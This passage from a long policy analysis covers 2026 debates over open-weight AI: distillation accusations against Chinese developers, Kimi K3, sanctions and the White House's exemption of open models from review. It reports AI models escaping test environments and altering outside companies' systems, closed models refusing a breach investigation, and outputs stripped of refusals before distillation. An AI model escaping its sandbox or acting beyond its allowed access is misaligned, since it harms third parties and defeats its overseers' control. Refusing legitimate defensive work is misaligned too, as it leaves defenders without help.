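The hardest question is what should happen when officials miss the deadline. Under the film cases, the speaker wins by default, and a court can still stop later screenings if the film turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a missed deadline could do great harm if the default favoured release. A default against release would let officials block a model by doing nothing, which is the abuse these protections exist to prevent. One solution would be a single short extension that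 only a judge could grant, after seeing the test results in private.

### How far the encryption comparison holds

Opponents of controls on weights can point to how the encryption dispute ended. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, when people around the world were already using the program. Meanwhile, American companies sold foreigners software with deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using some of that weak code.

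This history is a useful guide to enforcement because a small model's file spreads as easily as PGP did. The weakened software also shows the risk of giving foreign users a deliberately less secure or less capable model while keeping a better one at home, since the weaker product can remain in use after the policy behind it ends.

The comparison with encryption is weaker on cost. A competent programmer could write a working encryption program from a paper without a large budget, so American controls withheld very little that foreigners couldn't make themselves. A frontier model can cost over $100 million in computing alone, and a foreign company that has to repeat the work may lose months. At $3.30 per chip-hour, the 30-billion-parameter student model would cost about $5 million to train, if its developer had access to a good teacher model. Controls on small models are therefore likely to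 delay foreign developers less than controls on the frontier models behind them, but more than the encryption rules did.

The comparison is even weaker as a claim about speech. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which a programmer could read, learn from and scan back into a computer. The weights of a 12-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits each and printed at 3,000 characters a page, would fill four million pages, and no reader could learn from them how the model works.

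The largest difference between encryption and these models is in what they do. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the government objected that it could no longer read some people's messages. A model that finds software flaws can also protect its user, but it can help that user break into someone else's computer. So the security benefits of free encryption are not much evidence that free hacking models would also be good for security. Making that case requires evidence about the models themselves, including how quickly defenders can fix the flaws the models find.

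## The dispute over distillation and Chinese open models

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of the model's ability by training on the answers the developer sells. In 2026 American companies and the White House accused Chinese developers of collecting such answers in bulk, training their own models on them and publishing the weights. There is good evidence that Chinese developers collected the answers, but it is much harder to tell how much the answers improved their models, or how much of that improvement carries over to a model small enough to run on a laptop.

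### The alleged volumes

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24,000 fake accounts* gives each company's share and says that Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a model's reasoning, but did not name a company.

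*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, collects these accusations. It defines adversarial distillation as extracting a US model's abilities at scale, through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. The table applies Lambert's per-exchange range to each company, assuming that their exchanges were equally long.

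| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |

CNAS overstates the scale when it writes that the total, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much text as R1's dataset, and on the actual split DeepSeek collected less than R1's dataset. The volumes alleged for Moonshot and MiniMax are still large, given that DeepSeek needed only 800,000 sample answers to train its small models of January 2025.

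In September Anthropic reported a much higher figure, nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At Lambert's rate, that would be 1.9 to 5 trillion tokens, or up to a third of all the text used to train the 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example.

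These counts could be too low because they leave out undetected campaigns, as CNAS points out, or too high because they may include ordinary use. Many Chinese customers reach blocked American models through "transfer stations", resellers that pool accounts and route requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access had made over 50,000 sales, and that one relay company lists a "ban cost" among its normal expenses. A station's traffic can mix a company's data collection with ordinary requests, such as for help with a translation.

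Anthropic can read the prompts that arrive at its own servers, even if it can't tell who sent them. It may see much less when a customer uses Claude through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models.

### What the answers can teach

A developer can use another company's model at several points in training. The simplest way is to train a new model on the other model's replies. Replies are more useful for training if they include the original model's reasoning, so American companies often hide it, and people collecting the replies write prompts designed to extract it. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

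CNAS also describes ways to use a strong model without training the student to imitate it. A developer can ask the strong model to find errors and duplicates in training data collected elsewhere. It can also have the strong model grade the student's attempts at a problem, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable for tasks that are hard to check, such as converting a large program into another language without breaking any features. A grade can be a single word, so the amount of text a company extracts is a poor guide to how much it benefits. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered if it used them for grading.

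A model's answers don't reveal its weights, its architecture or the full text it learned from, and they don't supply the chips to train a competitor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts to stop distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model's performance on particular tasks. Limits on computing power have more effect on pretraining. CNAS thinks extracted text can help with pretraining too, which is more plausible for trillions of tokens than for the billions alleged in February.

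Distillation does not necessarily transfer a model's safeguards. Whoever collects the teacher model's outputs can delete every refusal before training, so the student model gains the teacher's skills without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

In her Senate testimony, Toner said that public information does not show how much of China's progress comes from distillation, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She also listed other leaks: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023; a jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips; and in April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. A valuable trade secret may be one sentence long, so a stolen message could be more useful than a great many model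 answers.

CNAS infers a large benefit from the effort Chinese companies put into distillation, writing that if it were not helping them "it would be a remarkable strategic error". The effort suggests only that the companies expected some benefit, since buying answers makes sense even if they save just a few weeks. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't establish the size of the benefit either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of a decision to concentrate on skills that sell.

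Some newer evidence comes from what Chinese developers did when American models became harder to distill. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times. The Russian site iXBT's *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models after losing access to others. A company that slows down without American models' answers was probably gaining something from them. But these accounts are anonymous, and a 3-trillion-parameter model could run late for many other reasons. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model, on November 23.

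### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026, and published the weights later that month. In blind tests, developers preferred its front-end code (code for the part of a website that users see) to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Gordon's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. Sceptics rated K3 lower, about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

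On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), he also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and had acquired servers in Thailand with restricted Nvidia chips. Within days the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips, ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reports.

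Kratsios's claims are specific, but readers of his post cannot check the information behind them. The public dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the Commerce Department's letter, customers could use that model only from June 9 to 12 and from July 1 onwards. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have queried Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3 came out. That is far too short to have shaped the pretraining of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but it could have been long enough for some late post-training. For comparison, Anthropic says that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

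Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. It could have done so regardless of when Fable 5 became available, so K3 may draw more on Claude models in general than on the one Kratsios named.

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. The accusation could also be true, because a company can design a better architecture and then refine the model with another model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* translates the statement.

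Treasury officials warned that sanctions could follow industrial-scale theft of intellectual property. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season".

### From K3 to a laptop

K3 is too large to run on a small machine. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 1,400 GB, more than two of the eight-chip servers described earlier can hold. Even at the 1.2 bits per weight that PrismML reached with Bonsai, they would take up 420 GB, about 70 times the memory an iPhone app can use. K3's scores are therefore no evidence that phone-sized models are close to the frontier.

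K3 matters to the debate because developers could use it to train smaller models. Anyone with enough servers can generate training text with K3 without an account or a limit on requests. Because the weights are public, they can also read the probability K3 assigns to every token, which Fable's customers could not get from its text. A developer of small models can therefore distill K3 more thoroughly than Moonshot could have distilled Fable. CNAS similarly warns that after one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distill them freely from that developer's model.

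Each round of distillation loses some ability, however, as the scores of R1's small students showed. If K3 learned only part of what Fable can do, a phone-sized student of K3 would learn only part of that. Abilities can pass from an American model to a small Chinese one this way, but in July 2026 the most worrying one, skill at cyber tasks, had barely begun to do so. K3 was still far behind the leading American models on those tasks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

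### Chinese models on devices everywhere

Jared Dunnmon argues in *Foreign Affairs* that devices everywhere may come to run Chinese models. On this view, even a harmless, honestly developed free model could be a strategic problem, because the country that supplies it gains influence over the products built on it.

Since February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of the tokens that US companies send through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, with a peak of 46%. The average for the previous year was 11%, according to ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026). Most of that work runs on servers, so the figures are weak evidence about use on devices. National Law Review reports a more relevant figure, that Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Bonsai is one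 of these Qwen derivatives, so an iPhone owner who uses a Californian company's app could be running a Chinese model without knowing it.

It is less clear what power this gives China. Neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch off a model on someone's phone, and a user who dislikes the political slant of its answers can retrain it. Commercial dependence is more likely. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with free weights leading customers to related paid products. A company that has built its software on Qwen also relies on Alibaba to release new versions.

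In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. ASPI reports that the officials feared the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Limits would hurt foreign companies that depend on Chinese updates, and would achieve part of what American supporters of a ban want without any action by the US government. ASPI says Chinese companies supply practically all current open-weight language models. That leaves out Google's Gemma 4, but the largest models have few close substitutes.

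### The remedies and their status

Officials and researchers have proposed measures against the companies that collect the answers, the models they publish and the businesses that distribute them.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | List companies that extract US models' abilities and authorize sanctions | A House committee passed it in April 2026 |
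| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Let Commerce control remote use of restricted technology | Not yet law in November 2026 |
| Emergency order on AI services | Bar Americans from serving named foreign companies | CNAS proposed it in June 2026 |
| Entity List additions | Require licences to send controlled items to named companies | Expected in July 2026 |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Penalize companies over stolen technology | Imposed on five Chinese entities in October 2026 |
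| Bans on particular models | Forbid the use or distribution of a named model in the US | The White House reportedly favoured them in July 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | Penalize websites and cloud firms that supply banned weights | Commentators have argued for reaching these firms |
| Limits on overseas computing | License large amounts of remote computing for Chinese firms | In force since November 19, 2026 |

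CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over adversarial distillation. The order would at first forbid American companies from providing AI services to certain Chinese developers and block the property of the resellers that help them. If the developers continued, the order would block their property too. CNAS prefers this to relying on the Entity List alone, because the Commerce Department did not then treat a hosted model's answers as subject to its export rules. Ten days after CNAS published the proposal, the department told Anthropic that foreign use of its new models required a licence.

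In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. The sanctions in October instead used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) says they concerned alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology and were the first under that law against Chinese entities. It is less clear whether the act would cover answers bought through a false account. Toner describes distillation as a breach of contract, and says it could count as improperly acquiring trade secrets to the extent that it recreates a competitor's training data. The fake accounts are an easier target, since CNAS thinks using them may be wire fraud.

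A week after the October sanctions, China published draft rules that would let it restrict trade, investment and travel for foreign companies it accuses of taking Chinese trade secrets. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* had warned that bans invite retaliation, and the draft rules suggest that sanctions also invite it.

So far, the limits on hosted models and computing seem to have had more effect than the threats against published weights. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it lost all of that rented capacity, it expects the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times. Some data centres that already serve customers like Moonshot have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. These limits don't affect K3, whose weights will still be available for distillation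 while Moonshot looks for chips to train its successor.

### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement one, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. A government's ability to implement a ban depends mostly on the size of the model.

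Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban is enforceable. People get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. The article compares a ban to gun laws, which improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

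A ban on cloud hosting would work fairly well for K3 within the United States. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs three eight-chip servers, which very few people own. If the big cloud companies refused to run it, most Americans would have to use another model. Foreign users could still find a cloud company outside American reach, so the ban would do little against attackers abroad.

A ban works badly for a phone-sized model because a user needs a hosting company only for the few minutes of the first download. The gun and nuclear comparisons both fail here because anyone can copy the file for free. A ban could still stop honest businesses from building the model into their products and make it harder for casual users to find, but the security argument is not about either group.

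A ban would also have to specify which models it covers. Hosting companies can block an exact copy of a file by comparing its digital fingerprint, but rounding the weights differently changes the fingerprint while leaving the model almost as capable. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American firm that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If Washington banned Qwen3.6-27B, it would have to decide whether Bonsai was also illegal. Exempting derivatives would make the ban easy to evade, while covering them would require a derivation test like New York's, with the same weaknesses.

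The harm from banning Chinese open-weight models depends on what their users would lose. The Atlantic Council recounts that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the hosted models that Hugging Face tried refused to help with the investigation, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A ban would have deprived it of that tool during the attack.

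Sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its hosted service, which would reduce the reward for copying an American model. But downloading the free weights involves no payment to Moonshot, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether it counted as doing business with a sanctioned company.

### The risk to ordinary distillation

Developers, universities and start-ups distill models every day. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its own models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to make its open model Olmo 3. A badly written rule could therefore do a lot of damage. The administration says it recognizes this, and Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation in the same week that he accused Moonshot. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate distillation as a possible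 basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open models broadly.

CNAS tries to protect such work by defining the offence through unauthorized access, large scale and a link to a foreign adversary. As written, the definition is narrow enough to do this. An American start-up that distilled Claude to build a rival would break Anthropic's terms but fall outside the definition. However, developers can change what counts as unauthorized by editing their own contracts. The foreign link therefore matters, because without it Congress would be giving private companies a federal law to use against their competitors.

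Enforcing the definition is harder, because a company can see accounts and prompts but usually has to guess their purpose. A chemistry department that sends 50,000 similar questions to build a free tutor looks much like a distillation campaign. Suppose one in a thousand business accounts is distilling illegally, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would catch 95 offenders and flag 999 innocent customers, so about 91% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a question about the customer's work, but much worse if it leads to an immediate ban or a place on a public list.

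Toner told the senators that many ways of restricting distillation would also affect legitimate use and make American products harder to buy. She recommended measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers, and asked the Justice Department to clarify that competition law allows companies to cooperate against distillation. CNAS agrees about competition law and suggests a shared database of suspicious signals that excludes the content of prompts. This should reduce false alarms, because a pattern that appears at several companies is better evidence of distillation than heavy use at one.

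### Who gains commercially

Anthropic and OpenAI lose money when a customer switches to a cheaper Chinese model. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one widely followed test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost, according to ASPI. *The New York Times* reported that both American companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Publicly, Anthropic says it does not want a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Techdirt accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

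Many opponents of restrictions also have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and The Decoder notes that many of the companies behind July's industry letter want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Start-ups want free models to lower their costs. Moonshot and Alibaba gain foreign users who might never have paid for an unfamiliar Chinese service.

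Cloud companies and OpenAI both have conflicting interests. Cloud companies are supposed to help detect distillation of the American models they host, but CNAS points out that they also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the companies Anthropic accused of distillation in February. OpenAI signed the letter against restricting open models and publishes some of its own, but it reportedly lobbied for limits on the Chinese ones that compete with its paid service.

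## The open letter and the White House exemption of 2026

Reports in July 2026 that Washington might ban Chinese open models alarmed the American companies that use them or sell access to them. On July 24, 25 companies and organizations published a joint letter defending open weights. Eleven days later, the White House told AI developers that its new safety reviews would not cover open-weight models.

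Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the first 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI signed days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and PrismML, which made Bonsai. Anthropic did not sign. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the late signatures show how little the letter means, because a company gives up nothing by signing.

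The signatories' requests are mild: more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. Their case that openness is still the safer policy depends on claims about defenders, inspection, concentration and foreign competition, and the evidence for these claims is uneven.

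### Whether defenders need open models

The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best example is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed three days before the letter. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models chained several previously unknown software flaws, escaped their test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

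In an account of the investigation quoted by Brookings, Hugging Face says its staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The staff then turned to an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

This shows that closed models can fail defenders when they most need help, but not that defenders need open models as strong as the attacker's. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier, and it was still good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that wouldn't refuse the work. A hosting company can provide that by giving approved defenders a version that refuses less, much as Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved institutions.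 But approval takes time, and the victim of an attack may not want to send its logs to another company.

Attackers can also use GLM-5.2 to study exploits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this part of the letter and says that which side gains more depends on the kind of attack. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The Hugging Face breach is not evidence of how attack and defence compare in biology.

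The argument about defenders may be stronger for small models than for large ones. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics points out that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. He thinks local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing, review logs and sort security alerts at that scale. These jobs are easier than investigating a new kind of attack, so developers could supply many defenders without publishing the weights of their best models.

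### Whether outsiders can inspect weights

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws. Mowshowitz replies that this argument mostly doesn't apply to weights. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it and send the correction to everyone who installs updates, but a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model has no faulty line to point to, and a safer version wouldn't replace the copies people already have.

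Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Testers could have found much of this by querying a hosted model, but they need the weights to test, for example, how well a safeguard survives retraining.

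Mowshowitz relays a suggestion from Neil Chowdhury that companies let researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights. This would preserve much of the scientific benefit of open weights, but the company would decide who got access and might exclude critics.

Faults can go undetected even when a model's weights are public. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a November report by two House committees warned that ordinary security evaluations might not detect problems in Chinese open models. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system. Timing is a more serious problem for the signatories, because the public can inspect the weights only after the developer can no longer recall them. If inspection makes open models safe, some of it should happen before release.

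### Closed models as single points of failure

Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, one of the first signatories, and the figure leaves out models that companies run themselves. By contrast, 60% of the token requests OpenRouter received from the United States in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, Uren reports. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are unlikely to be typical.

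The June order against Anthropic is better evidence than either figure. Because of a single letter from the Commerce Department, every customer lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A company running an open model on its own server would have carried on as usual.

Concentration affects privacy too. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* recounts that in January a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news organizations suing it. OpenAI could produce them because it had stored them. Someone who runs a model on a laptop leaves no such record with a provider, and laptops are becoming more capable. More than thirty laptop models with a new Nvidia chip and up to 128 GB of memory were due in the autumn of 2026, able to run AI models of about 120 billion parameters.

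Open models can also concentrate risk. If one of Alibaba's widely used Qwen models has a hidden flaw, the many models built on it may inherit the flaw, and Alibaba can't repair them. A company that hosts a closed model can often fix it for everyone at once. So open weights protect users well against outages and sudden government orders, but not against a fault in a widely used base model.

### Whether restriction moves development abroad

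Foreign developers used the June order to promote their models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders, according to an article in Lawfare. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". None of them could have trained a model in a day or two, so the order may have changed their advertising and timing but did not move any development abroad. Because the order restricted closed models, it is also an imperfect test of what would happen if the US government restricted open ones.

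Stout describes a study that has better evidence but concerns older technology. After the United States tightened export controls in 2007, Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term. The affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Denying foreigners a product can therefore encourage them to develop their own.

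A rule on what American companies may publish would work differently. Chinese developers would have the same tools as before but fewer American competitors, so users would probably switch to Chinese models before any laboratory relocated. How many switched would depend on the rule, since a ban would leave them with foreign models, while a test lasting a few weeks would only make them wait. The letter objected to "premature restrictions" without distinguishing bans from tests, and the government's next decision was about tests.

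### What the White House decided

In June, Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On August 4, administration officials discussed the resulting framework with AI executives at a closed meeting. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. The government would test these models before release. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in *The Straits Times*, adds that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption.

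According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published the document in September.

| Reported point | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
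| The review covers closed American models with top hacking ability | Ramkumar | People familiar with the matter, unnamed |
| American open-weight models are exempt | Ramkumar | People familiar with the matter, unnamed |
| Chinese open-weight models are exempt | The Straits Times | People familiar with the matter, unnamed |
| Nothing in the framework restricts open models after release | Axios | Its own account of the unpublished text |

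Axios describes a narrower promise than the exemption in the other reports. Reports of the wider exemption rely on unnamed sources, although several outlets carried them within a day. Under the narrower promise not to restrict released models, the government could still review an American model the week before its release, when a review would be most useful. That promise also gives up little, because the government has few ways to restrict published weights. Published technology generally falls outside export controls, and Stout notes that the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

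Companies may be under more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ramkumar writes that executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. The people he spoke to expected the review to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. They also warned that companies and officials might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

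The official explanations don't quite address why open models are exempt from a review that is already voluntary. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which has a "tremendous role". He argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government adopted it. This argument supports making reviews voluntary, but it doesn't explain the exemption.

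Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to cooperate with Washington, and that Moonshot has little reason to. This is a better reason for the exemption, at least for Chinese models. For American models, Kyle Chan of Brookings inferred that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

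The exemption probably changed little in August 2026. The strongest open models were Chinese, so a voluntary American programme was unlikely to review them, and few if any American open models would have met the standard for hacking ability. A model small enough to run on a phone would have been far below it. The exemption matters more as a precedent for when an American company wants to publish a model that does meet the standard.

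The exemption also leaves a gap for frontier-derived models. The government may review a closed frontier model and find its hosted safeguards adequate. If the developer then distills that model into a small one and publishes the weights, those safeguards no longer apply, and no one has to show the government the small model.

### The case against the exemption

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in Tech Policy Press that the industry's campaign "overshot its mark". He agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but says they should still face a risk review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems. The model then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that business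 decision should exempt it from the testing that version 1.1 needed.

He could have gone further. A developer can fix a hosted model after release but not an open-weight one, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. The framework wrongly treats it as more important for hosted ones.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He thinks a ban would be useless because stopping American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. He writes that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors had to pay for tests it already runs, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei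 would also exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This would presumably exempt most models small enough to run on a phone, so even the leading proposal for equal treatment would rarely cover the models that are hardest to supervise.

Testing an open model can be useful even though anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards. A tester can remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the result stays useful however users alter the model's refusals. MacCarthy answers the common objection that such testing is pointless by saying that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is weak, because a hosting company can close the account of someone who tries.

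Supporters of the exemption raise the stronger objection that a review could slow American developers while Chinese ones publish whenever they like. Brookings warns that rules penalizing open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. MacCarthy's solution is to require every model, including foreign ones, to pass a review before entering the American market. This would give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate, but it depends on enforcement against cloud companies and download sites, which is much less effective for a small file than for Kimi K3.

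Applying the same rules to open and closed models can also amount to a ban on open ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that Mowshowitz discusses, would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. No developer can do that to downloaded weights, so the bill covers only hosted copies. Advocates of open models have good reason to fear a later amendment that removes this limit. Open developers can, however, comply with a requirement to test models before release.

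The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is a government that favours one kind of model over another. That is a fair objection to a ban, but it also applies to the exemption. Under the August framework, if two American companies have equally capable models, only the company that can still withdraw its model has to show it to the government.

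Some proposals fall between a ban and an exemption. Özcan and colleagues would let the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release each model. The Manhattan Institute would give leading developers the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

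Each of these plans needs a competent tester. The government's centre for AI testing has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report that América TeVé carried as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It has no permanent director, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A developer might reasonably worry that a review by the centre would be slow or political.

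### Dean Ball's economic argument

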